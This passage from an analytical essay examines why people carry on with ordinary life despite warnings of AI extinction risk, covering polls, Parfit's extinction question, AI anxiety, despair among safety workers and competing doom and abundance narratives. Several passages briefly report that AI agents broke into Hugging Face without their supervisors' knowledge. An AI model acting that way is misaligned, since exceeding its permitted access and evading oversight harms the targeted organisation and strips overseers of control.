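The median respondent in the first group also thought the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on preventing extinction, though probably few in the group were thinking of a real budget.

People who answer like this may be sincere. Someone can think extinction is likely while answering the question, yet never connect that thought with their mortgage or their daughter's university fees. Pollsters could test this by asking the same voters when they expect extinction to happen and whether they expect to draw a pension.

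### How bad people think extinction would be

Perhaps people carry on because they don't think extinction would be especially bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people hold this view, with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. In their first study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. In the later work by Coleman and colleagues, between 66 and 70 per cent did, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad.

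Schubert and colleagues then adapted a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference is four times as large in number of deaths. But survivors could rebuild, and only the last outcome ends human history, so anyone who cares most about the long future should choose the second difference. Parfit did, and he expected most people to disagree with him.

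He was right about that. To find out why, the researchers gave other groups altered versions of the story. The table shows, for each group, the share of people giving the usual ranking who thought the second gap was larger and so found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the story | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
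| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

When people consider human extinction, they usually think first of those who would die. More people gave weight to what comes afterwards when the scenario involved fewer human deaths or when the researchers mentioned the distant future, although the result for the infertility scenario among Americans could be due to chance. People who work on reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. A safety researcher may therefore think the same risk deserves more attention than her neighbour thinks it does, because the neighbour sees extinction as one of several possible terrible disasters.

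The neighbour might still give priority to preventing extinction if it seemed likely enough. Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction from any cause was this century, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. Among Americans, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the median threshold was 30 per cent. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent. Most people seem to have a threshold and to think the current risk is below it.

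Two experiments cast doubt on that. In the first, researchers asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Afterwards, this group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other half. But when they chose between extinction and issues such as healthcare, the two groups' priorities were no different. In the second experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. The lesson didn't change their priorities either, and they gave lower estimates of the risk than people who hadn't had it.

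People don't seem to base their priorities on how likely they think extinction is, at least not in the way they describe to researchers. They may care more about people who are suffering now, a possibility Coleman and colleagues didn't examine closely. These studies date from 2022 to 2024 and cover extinction from every cause, so they can't show how the warnings of 2026 affected people's views.

### Numbness and distance

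Lifton developed the idea of psychic numbing from his interviews with survivors of Hiroshima, whose feelings had shut down when they faced more death than they could take in. Applying this to someone who has read an article about superintelligence and gone back to work is a stretch, since nothing has yet overwhelmed them. The people who called extinction neither good nor bad might be numb, but they might equally have reasoned that nobody would be left to mind. The answers to Parfit's question also count against numbness as a general explanation, because Schubert and colleagues think people's strong feelings for the victims lead them to overlook the future. To test for numbing properly, researchers would need to measure how people's feelings change as the number of deaths grows, which a poll can't do.

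Psychological distance is a simpler explanation. A danger can seem remote because it is far off in time, threatens other people, or is hard to picture. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. He found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument from the self-reference effect. People tend to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

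In the ABC poll, far more people saw a high risk of hacking (73 per cent) or of many job losses (65 per cent) than of extinction. This seems to fit an explanation based on psychological distance. But hacking and job losses are also more likely than extinction on almost any view, so the poll can't show whether the gap comes from distance or from a sensible judgement of the odds.

The summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether people worry more when danger seems closer, since the break-ins by AI agents were real events and Coxon spoke of danger within the decade. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. About 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen only from 36 per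 cent in August to 39, which may be due to chance. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives barely changed between March and September. If distance keeps people calm, reading the news doesn't make the danger feel much closer. However, neither question was about extinction, and a break-in at a company few people had heard of is still remote from most people's lives.

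### What one person can do

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He also mentioned *Terminator*, and said that the technology was "going to evolve" and that he could do nothing to control it.

Many people doubt that they can do much to reduce the risk, but fewer believe that nothing can be done. When Coleman and colleagues asked whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, 92 per cent of the Americans surveyed said yes. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated governments' ability to make a meaningful difference at 5.8, companies' at 4.9 and a typical citizen's at 3.0.

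This is a good explanation of why so few people campaign. It explains less well why AI ranks low among political issues, because a voter who trusts governments to reduce the risk could rank AI first and leave the work to them. Such voters may not know whom to vote for. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, so more than half have no reason to choose one party over the other on this issue.

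### Underestimating growth

If the power of a technology doubles every six months, it is four times as great after a year. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every year will predict that it will be 16 times as great after five years, but the true figure is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias, and highly educated people make it even when they know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias leads the public to dismiss scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI as unrealistic.

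Underestimating exponential growth may be why some people aren't worried about AI, if AI does keep improving exponentially, which experts disagree about. But it can't explain why people who are worried carry on with ordinary life. Someone who underestimates growth should think catastrophe is unlikely or far away. A quarter of voters in The Argument's poll said extinction was likely, and understanding exponentials better would only give them another reason to think so.

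### Avoiding thoughts of death

Terror management theory is an influential account of how people live with the knowledge that they will die. According to the theory, this knowledge would terrify people if they weren't protected by a worldview that makes life seem meaningful and by the sense that they are living up to it. Reminders of death should therefore make people defend that worldview more strongly. In a classic experiment, American students read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Students who had first written about their own deaths favoured the writer of the pro-American essay more strongly than students who had first written about something else.

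Trippenbach and colleagues use this theory to suggest that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then triggers their defences, so most dismiss it. They add that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. In Many Labs 4, a large replication project, several laboratories repeated the experiment with the two essays and couldn't reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the theory's originators. One failure doesn't refute a theory supported by many other experiments, and people may well avoid thinking about death for ordinary reasons, such as finding it unpleasant. But the effect is clearly less dependable than campaigners would need it to be.

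Trippenbach and colleagues' own results also fit the theory badly, because death didn't put people off when it was the death of a particular child. People in their focus groups kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and messages about children were among the most successful they tested.

### A message test by campaigners

That test is the most direct evidence of which AI warnings appeal to the public. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers used these choices to calculate which messages would be most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

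Jobs came first among the themes, and children did nearly as well. Weapons had modest appeal, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral. A different set of warnings about extinction might also have done better. In this kind of test, something has to come last even if every message is persuasive. Nobody signed a petition or wrote to a representative, so the test measured what people found compelling, which may not be what would get them to act.

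The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI. This gives them a reason to prefer a clear recommendation. But they also take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish to find that it was a poor campaign message. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that the resulting laws could also reduce existential risk.

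Their result fits The Argument's poll, but it doesn't explain why existential risk came last. People may have found it too distant or too grim. They may also have thought a petition about jobs was more likely to achieve something.

### Forty years with the bomb

Americans had lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades before anyone asked them about AI. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on how they responded to it. The typical person thought a nuclear war would be horrific but seldom worried about it, and did nothing to bring about the nuclear weapons freeze they favoured. The public in 2026 seems to respond to superintelligence in much the same way. Fiske's review also found that people who became activists against nuclear weapons tended to be more confident that political action could work.

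Concern about nuclear war also grew in the early 1980s, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were bad, and declined later in the decade as they improved (Schatz and Fiske, *International Reactions to the Threat of Nuclear War*, 1992). Both countries still had thousands of warheads. People may have grown tired of being afraid, but they may also have noticed that war had become less likely. Similarly, if concern about AI falls, the fall alone won't show whether people have become numb or are responding to good news.

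The television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on the United States, is hard to reconcile with the idea that people shut out messages about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with moving public opinion in 1983. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract at the time, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a plausible defence of the self-reference effect but not of terror management, since those memories should have made the film a more powerful reminder of death.

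The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. People use AI for everyday tasks such as writing emails, and half of Americans told the ABC pollsters that it was good for them personally. People could oppose the bomb without giving up anything they enjoyed. But fear of nuclear war persisted after people stopped marching, and most of those who still hold it presumably carry on with ordinary life. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 34 per cent chose climate change.

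### Whether carrying on is reasonable

Ordinary life under a serious threat may not need a special explanation, though all of these explanations assume it does. Martin, who put the risk at 20 per cent, still had good reason to pay into his pension. Most other ordinary plans also still make sense, and safety researchers make them too. If someone can do almost nothing about the risk, worrying all day would make her life worse without making anyone safer.

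Schubert and colleagues mention a related argument from economics. A lower risk of extinction is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, and the world does less than nearly everyone would like, even if nobody is numb to the risk or in denial about it.

How far this justifies doing nothing depends on whose interests one counts. Suppose a woman spends her evenings campaigning for a year, and this lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Her own prospects hardly change, and a smoke alarm would have done more for her safety. But with about eight billion people alive, she saves eight lives in expectation, which is a very good result for a year of evenings. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. It could be much larger or zero, or her campaign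 could backfire. Someone who carries on as normal may be acting reasonably in their own interests and still be neglecting a way to help other people with relatively little effort.

If people are being reasonable in this sense, they should at least support measures that involve little sacrifice and don't depend on their own efforts, and most do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be a good thing. Psychic numbing and terror management give no obvious reason to expect such majorities.

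The 6 per cent in The Argument's poll are harder to explain this way. Naming AI as a top issue would have required no sacrifice from the voters, and no more effort than saying that extinction was likely. Some may have listed only the problems they thought a politician could solve, and others may not have meant "likely" very seriously. The pollsters could separate the two groups by asking voters who think extinction is likely what they want a government to do about it and what they would be willing to pay.

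## Worry, anxiety and despair

Some people who fear AI lie awake or can't concentrate, and they may call this "AI anxiety". *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026) describes a patient who used almost those words. The patient had a persistent unease, which Blashki thinks many people share, but wasn't having panic attacks or describing clinical anxiety. Someone else who said the same thing might be ill, burnt out, grieving or in despair. These states can look alike from outside, because any of them can stop a person sleeping or working, but they involve different beliefs.

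| State | What the person believes | What they feel | What they tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate worry | The danger is real, and some attention to it may help | Concern that comes and goes | Learn more, act or decide not to, then get on with other things |
| Anxiety disorder | Danger is always close, and they must keep watch | Apprehension they can't control, tension | Check the news, seek reassurance, avoid reminders |
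| Burnout | The work may matter, but they can't keep doing it | Exhaustion, detachment | Withdraw from the job |
| Grief | They have lost something they love, or soon will | Sorrow, often in waves | Mourn and slowly adjust |
| Despair | What they value is out of reach, and effort is pointless | Hopelessness, sometimes an odd calm | Stop trying |

Burnout and despair are easy to confuse because both can make people give up. The World Health Organization defines burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that hasn't been managed successfully, and doesn't class it as a medical condition. A burnt-out researcher can still think her research is important and may want to return after three months off, while someone in despair might still see no point in the work after the same break.

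People can grieve whether or not they think effort is useful. A woman can mourn the future she had expected for her children and lobby a senator the next morning. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychology website Clearer Thinking, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a few days after a death people may eat breakfast without thinking about the death and then feel overwhelmed in the afternoon. Such grief comes and goes, unlike fear that stays equally intense all day for months.

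### When worry is excessive

Intense worry is not necessarily a disorder. In the research review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), Jo, a psychiatrist in South Korea, notes that AI anxiety is not an established psychiatric diagnosis. Jo regards it as a reaction to stress that can make existing problems worse, and asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear reflects realistic risks or has become persistently out of proportion to the actual threat.

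Clinicians can check many fears against data. If a patient is afraid of flying, the clinician can look up how often airliners crash. There is no comparable record for the risk that superintelligence will kill everyone, and experts' guesses range from 0 to almost 100 per cent. A therapist who agrees with Yann LeCun may therefore see a patient's fear as irrational, while one who agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky may see the same fear as realistic.

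The size of the possible harm also makes it difficult to judge when worry is excessive. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes the worry in generalised anxiety disorder as out of proportion to the likelihood or impact of the feared event. Suppose an hour of worry is a fair response to a 1 per cent chance that one person will die. If worry should increase in proportion to the number of deaths, a 1 per cent chance that eight billion people will die would justify eight billion hours, or more than 900,000 years. By that standard nobody could worry too much about extinction, so it cannot be used to decide who is ill.

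Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, asked him how much anxiety would be right for problems this big. He asked in reply what the anxiety was for. Vigilance prepares people for drastic action, but it is bad for their bodies and minds if it never stops. He then borrowed a thought experiment from David Burns, who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy, and asked her where she would set a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. Rodriguez had been inclined to think that her fear was proportionate to the truth. She said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero, and she could want this without lowering her estimate of the risk.

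The manual's other criteria for generalised anxiety disorder don't depend on p(doom) either. The person must have worried about several things, on most days, for at least six months, and must find the worry hard to control. The worry must also come with symptoms such as restlessness or poor sleep, and cause significant distress or impairment. Someone who worries only about AI wouldn't quite fit, however badly they felt, because the worry must be about more than one thing.

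Worry about AI can be a problem however large or small the risk is. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a woman in New Hampshire who has three young children and obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading the latest predictions of doom, and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost continuously for several days. She felt that if she kept thinking about it, she would somehow be safe, but this would not protect her even if the predictions were correct.

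Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe even when he doesn't check. Rodriguez objected that flying is safe, whereas existential risks are not under control. But she agreed that reading every piece of AI news does nothing to control them.

Clinicians can disagree even about whether worry has impaired someone's life. Suppose a 30-year-old engineer leaves a well-paid job to campaign for a pause in AI development, and decides not to have children. A clinician who thinks the risk is negligible may think fear has damaged her life, while another may see a considered sacrifice. They would agree more easily on smaller things, such as whether she can forget about AI for an evening. Justin Matthews, one of the therapists who spoke to CBS News, describes people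 who are no longer present with their friends and family because their minds are full of what-ifs.

### What the scales measure

Researchers have several questionnaires on AI anxiety, but they barely measure fear of extinction. Jo recommends the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, on which people rate statements from 1 to 7. The statements cover learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, unease about humanlike machines and sociotechnical blindness. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone but is good with computers and has a secure job could score quite low.

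Researchers also disagree about what sociotechnical blindness is. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* defines it as concern that people will misuse AI and that its social consequences are hard to foresee. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* defines it as misconceptions about how autonomous AI is and the belief that it may operate independently of human oversight. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without their supervisors' knowledge, so the belief that AI may act without oversight is hard to dismiss as a misconception, and researchers who treat it as a symptom may be measuring how much people know about such incidents.

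In a narrative review, Jo sorts AI anxiety into five kinds, one of which is fear for humanity's survival. The others are fears of failing to keep up, of losing one's job or role, of systems that nobody can explain or control, and of a blurred boundary between people and machines. The categories are helpful for sorting patients' fears, but the review doesn't estimate how many people have each kind.

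The evidence that AI anxiety causes other psychiatric symptoms is limited, as Jo acknowledges. In a study of 217 Romanian adults, stress related to AI technology accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in anxiety. But the researchers measured both at the same time, and anxious people may find new technology more stressful.

Jo also reports that people who understand AI better tend to be less anxious about it. Learning more could well reassure someone afraid of falling behind at work, but it may not reassure someone afraid of extinction, since the AI experts in Field's survey who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety research.

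The word "existential" also causes confusion. Psychologists use "existential anxiety" for unease about death, meaning and guilt, not for fear of human extinction. In Infobae's report, the psychiatrist Tracy Foose describes "a form of existential terror" at the thought that someone could make a convincing digital double of her. Coleman reports that the psychologist Yuxin Sun traces existential dread about AI to a sense of having lost control and meaning. So when half the therapists at the Oregon workshop said that clients brought up existential worries about AI, some of those clients may have been worried about whether they were still useful.

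Edgington and Nelson (2026), in *AI and Existential Dread*, argue that AI may be making teenagers feel inadequate and replaceable. Teenagers may be especially prone to such feelings because they are still working out who they are. The article is a short commentary with no original data, and Edgington and Nelson note that large studies remain scarce.

### The study in which 96 per cent feared death

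*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, in which 96 per cent had a fear of death in connection with AI and 92.7 per cent were anxious about meaninglessness. The paper warns of a possible "psychological pandemic".

The researchers recruited people through social media between July and December 2023 and excluded anyone who had been diagnosed with a mental disorder. Participants answered yes or no to 13 statements from a questionnaire first published in 2004, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." The researchers kept the wording but added a phrase before each statement asking people to answer in terms of recent developments in AI.

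Many people fear death, and participants could easily have responded to the original statement and ignored the phrase about AI. The researchers could have checked for this by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants the questionnaire without the phrase. If 96 per cent of that half had also feared death, AI would not have explained the result. Without this comparison group, the study can't show that AI caused any of the fear.

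Some of the study's own results suggest that AI had little effect on anxiety. Nearly half of the participants, 143 people, said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. Of these, 97 per cent feared death. Their average score for existential anxiety was 8.62 out of 13, compared with 8.65 for people who had tried ChatGPT.

The answers are also hard to believe. The figure of 96 per cent seems to include everyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one of two statements about death. Of the 300 participants, 271 agreed that they often thought about death and that it made them anxious, and 115 agreed that they were not anxious about death because they were prepared for it, so at least 86 must have agreed with both. And 82 per cent answered no to "I know life has meaning". The questionnaire was in English, although most of the participants were Saudi, and the full statement,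 "in terms of recent AI development, I know life has meaning", is confusing even for fluent readers.

People who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them at work had an average score of 9.35, compared with 5.85 for those who strongly disagreed. Fear for their jobs may have made people more anxious about life in general, but it is just as possible that generally calm people worry less about losing their jobs to AI.

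### People who work on catastrophic risks

In 2026 Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. 80,000 Hours published the results in its interview with Greenberg.

| Difficulty connected with the work | Share |
|---|---|
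| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent reported six of the listed difficulties. Only 22 per cent chose fear of death, although many respondents think about extinction as part of their job. Fifty-two per cent said their difficulties did at least moderate harm to their productivity, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

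Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Their clients' troubles often change over time. Some people are excited at first, because they have discovered something important that few others take seriously. They then enter a low-level state of emergency, compulsively monitoring the news and feeling unable to slow down. After more time in the field, some alternate between frantic work and collapse. Others grow hopeless as they realise the problem is harder than they thought.

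The survey can't show how common any of this is among AI safety workers. Its figures could be too high if people who are struggling were more likely to answer a survey about psychological difficulties, or too low because it missed people who had already left out of despair. Even in a random sample of 80 people, a figure of 29 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. That figure also combines hopelessness with depression, and it may include people who work on factory farming, where the suffering is already happening.

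Some respondents said that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for people whose mental health had improved. The survey may overrepresent such people, because those who became more anxious after starting had a reason to leave the work before Greenberg's team could ask them.

### The danger or the job

Young academics have many of the same troubles, though most don't expect their field to cause a catastrophe. In a survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In an earlier *Nature* survey of 6,320 PhD students, 49 per cent said their university had a culture of long hours. A review that combined nine studies of PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24 per cent and of anxiety in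 17 per cent.

Safety workers may therefore be suffering from long hours, insecure careers and competition for status, like other ambitious people in their twenties and thirties, although it is more flattering to attribute their distress to fear for humanity. Rodriguez acknowledged that part of her guilt about resting came from wanting people to admire her, and from feeling that she might be one of the few who could make a difference.

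Academia is a notoriously unhappy place to work, with low pay and far more PhDs than permanent posts, whereas AI safety is relatively well funded. If AI safety workers are as unhappy as academics despite better conditions, something else must be making them unhappy, and the danger from AI is a likely cause.

Many people in AI safety have no secure job. They move between fellowships that last a few months, applying for each new one. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, followed up 18 of its fellows five months after they finished. Three were working for established organisations and three were unemployed.

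The argument can't be settled from these figures because the surveys asked different questions. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than meeting a clinical threshold, so Greenberg's 54 per cent can't be compared with the 17 per cent of PhD students. A better comparison is the share of his respondents who showed signs of a disorder. He says that was very few, so on that measure they may even be healthier than PhD students. A survey could test the two explanations by asking safety workers about both their contracts and their p(doom). If the stakes cause the distress, people who think catastrophe is more likely should be more distressed than colleagues who have the same kind of job but think it less likely.

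A few of the difficulties do seem to come from the subject of AI risk itself. The therapists told Rodriguez about clients whose families think they have joined a cult, and others who have fallen out with close friends over whether working for an AI company makes catastrophe more likely.

### The argument for despair

People can also reason their way into despair. The argument usually goes something like this:

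1. Catastrophe is likely.
2. Nothing I do changes that.
3. What I value depends on avoiding it.
4. So nothing I do has a point.

Many experts would reject the argument's premise that catastrophe is likely, since the median estimate of its probability in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 per cent. But some informed people accept the premise, and they need a different answer to the argument.

One answer is that catastrophe would have to be certain, not just likely, to make ordinary efforts pointless. If the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the world goes on, and then it will matter whether someone brought up her children well or looked after her health. Greenberg replies to people who are certain of doom that they are overconfident. Given how much informed people disagree, he is surely right, although a 1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe may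 not be much comfort to someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent.

"Nothing I do changes that" is true if it means that one person can't prevent the catastrophe alone, but one person might still affect the outcome. Suppose a senator will support a bill if at least 500 voters ring her office, and 520 do. Together they win her support, even though she would still have given it if any one of them hadn't rung. But a voter deciding whether to ring doesn't know how many others will. If the number of other callers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will be exactly 499, in which case that voter's call decides whether the senator supports the bill.

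Real campaigns may offer much worse odds. If only 20 people are likely to call a senator, one more call will almost certainly make no difference, and one senator can't stop a race between companies in several countries. Someone could reasonably conclude that her efforts would do more good elsewhere, perhaps in a hospital or a school. She wouldn't be in despair, because she would still think that some of what she does has a point.

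The last step of the argument also has a gap, because the conclusion follows only if "likely" is replaced with "certain" and "what I value" with "everything I value". Both changes make the argument harder to believe. Few people value only things that depend on humanity's long-term survival. For example, a nurse who relieves a patient's pain tonight has still helped that patient, whatever happens in 2040.

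Hopelessness theory helps explain why the argument for despair can still be so powerful. The psychologists Lyn Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy proposed the theory in 1989 to explain one kind of depression. A person becomes hopeless when they expect that something they badly want won't happen, or that something they dread will, and that they can't change this. The argument starts from very similar beliefs.

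According to the hopelessness theory of depression, people are more likely to become hopeless if they think the cause of a bad event is lasting and affects many parts of their life. A student who fails one exam has to exaggerate to become hopeless, by deciding that she is stupid and will fail at everything, and a therapist can point this out. But extinction really would be permanent and affect everything, so a therapist has no such exaggeration to correct in someone who expects it.

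The theory describes how beliefs can make people depressed, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are justified. Depression can also produce the beliefs. Greenberg notes that depressed people often feel that the future has no value, and someone who already feels that way may find the argument about AI convincing because it fits their mood.

### Working at 95 per cent, giving up at 5

Someone could sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent and still go to work every day on AI policy, for the sake of the 5 per cent chance that it is avoided. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, and a 10 per cent chance that the outcome depends on people's choices. If he expects people to choose badly in half of the cases where their choices matter, his total is 90 + 5 = 95 per cent.

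Rodriguez similarly feels sad about the worlds in which nothing could have helped, and acts as if she is in one where her work can make a difference. Greenberg compares this attitude to that of a patient who is probably dying but might survive if they do everything right. The patient can accept that they will probably die and still take the treatment.

Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the risk is even higher than Daniel's, is a real example of someone who keeps trying to prevent catastrophe. His book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and someone who believes that about superintelligence has a strong reason to try to stop anyone from building it.

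Daniel's work doesn't prove that he has hope, since he may be working out of guilt or because he needs the salary. One way to find out would be to offer him a plan with a better chance of success. He will want to hear about it if he has hope, but he may not see why it matters if he is in despair.

Leila puts the risk at only 5 per cent, but she has left her job in AI safety and says there was no point in it. She can't have been persuaded by the argument for despair, because she thinks catastrophe is unlikely. She may be burnt out, in which case she might want to go back after a long rest. Or she may have decided, perhaps sensibly, that her own research was useless.

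It would help to know what else she has given up. If she has also stopped singing in her choir and answering her friends' messages, her opinion of AI research hardly explains why she stopped, and she may be depressed. A clinician could treat the depression without knowing whether 5 per cent is the right figure.

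## Stories of ruin and rescue

A forecast such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2100" leaves out how people would die, who would be to blame and what the listener should do in the meantime. A story can include all of this, along with rescuers and an ending, which makes it easier to remember and act on than a percentage.

Extra detail also makes a story less likely to be true. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent. The chance of one in which a system built in secret releases an engineered virus must be lower, because a catastrophe could happen in other ways. People often judge the detailed version to be more likely, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Sceptics can also be wrong if they refute the virus story and forget the other ways a catastrophe could happen.

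### Three stories about AI

In the extinction story, companies race to build a superintelligence that none of them can control, and it kills everyone. The best-known version is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* calls "a fully apocalyptic account".

In the story of abundance, progress frees people from disease, scarcity and perhaps death. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*, a review of a book by Adam Becker, describes a version in which superintelligent AI meets every need of a growing society in outer space. Becker criticizes this vision. Many optimists, however, expect no more than better medicine and higher incomes.

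In the critics' story, the danger is the industry itself. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) describe a subculture of people in the industry who believe they are building a machine god. The three writers think policymakers who worry about an AI apocalypse have fallen for Big Tech's narrative. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also wrote *The AI Con*. According to a review in the design magazine Eye, the book ends with a call to burst the bubble of hype and a checklist for "everyday resistance".

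| | Extinction | Abundance | An industry selling fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A race to build something nobody can control | Ever faster technical progress | Companies' pursuit of money and power |
| Villains | Reckless companies, then the AI | Disease, scarcity and people who want to slow AI down | Technology billionaires and those who repeat their claims |
| Rescuers | Governments that stop the race, safety researchers | Inventors and investors | Critics, organised workers |
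| The listener's part | Raise the alarm | Build, invest or wait | See through the hype and refuse to join in |
| Ending | Everyone dies unless the race stops in time | Long lives and plenty for all | The bubble bursts and attention returns to present harms |

The same event can fit all three stories. Someone who accepts the extinction story can see the attack on Hugging Face as an early warning, and an optimist can see it as a fault that engineers will fix. Bender and colleagues recommend an article by Eryk Salvaggio that rejects the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". An event that fits every story gives people little reason to choose one over another, even if it neatly fits the one they already believe.

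### What doomers and boosters share

In a passage of *The AI Con* that Bender and colleagues quote, Bender and Hanna call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable, that it will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will eventually be beneficial if people handle it well.

Yudkowsky's history gives the claim some support. According to the magazine Arc, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to bring on the Singularity, the moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow. He still expects superintelligence to be enormously powerful, but now expects it to kill everyone.

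The claim about inevitability fits him badly, though. The title of his book begins with "if", and he wants governments to make sure nobody builds superhuman AI. Amodei is a better match, since he expects great benefits if companies are careful, but even he thinks people can choose the pace of development.

A premise can be true even if opposing sides share it. Villagers who fear a new dam and villagers who look forward to it both assume that it will hold a lot of water, and they may well be right. To show that the doomers are wrong, Bender and Hanna must rely on their further claim that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even nonexistent. People have to judge that claim by looking at AI systems and the arguments about them.

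*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists the Distraction Argument, the complaint that talk of doom distracts from present harms, as one of the three most popular objections to worrying about extinction from AI. The complaint may be a good reason to talk about something else, but a warning can distract people from other problems and still be true.

People who look for selfish motives behind the warnings should also look for them among the critics. Bender and colleagues, for example, write that friends and neighbours come to them for reassurance, and the first item on their reading list is their own book, though neither fact makes them wrong.

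### Geraci and the promise of heaven

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to ideas in popular science books, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He compared the books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts, God will soon defeat evil and found a perfect kingdom, where the faithful will live forever in glorified bodies.

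Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four elements that the books share with the older texts:

- **Dualism.** The world has a good side and a bad one. For Moravec and Kurzweil, these are mind and body.
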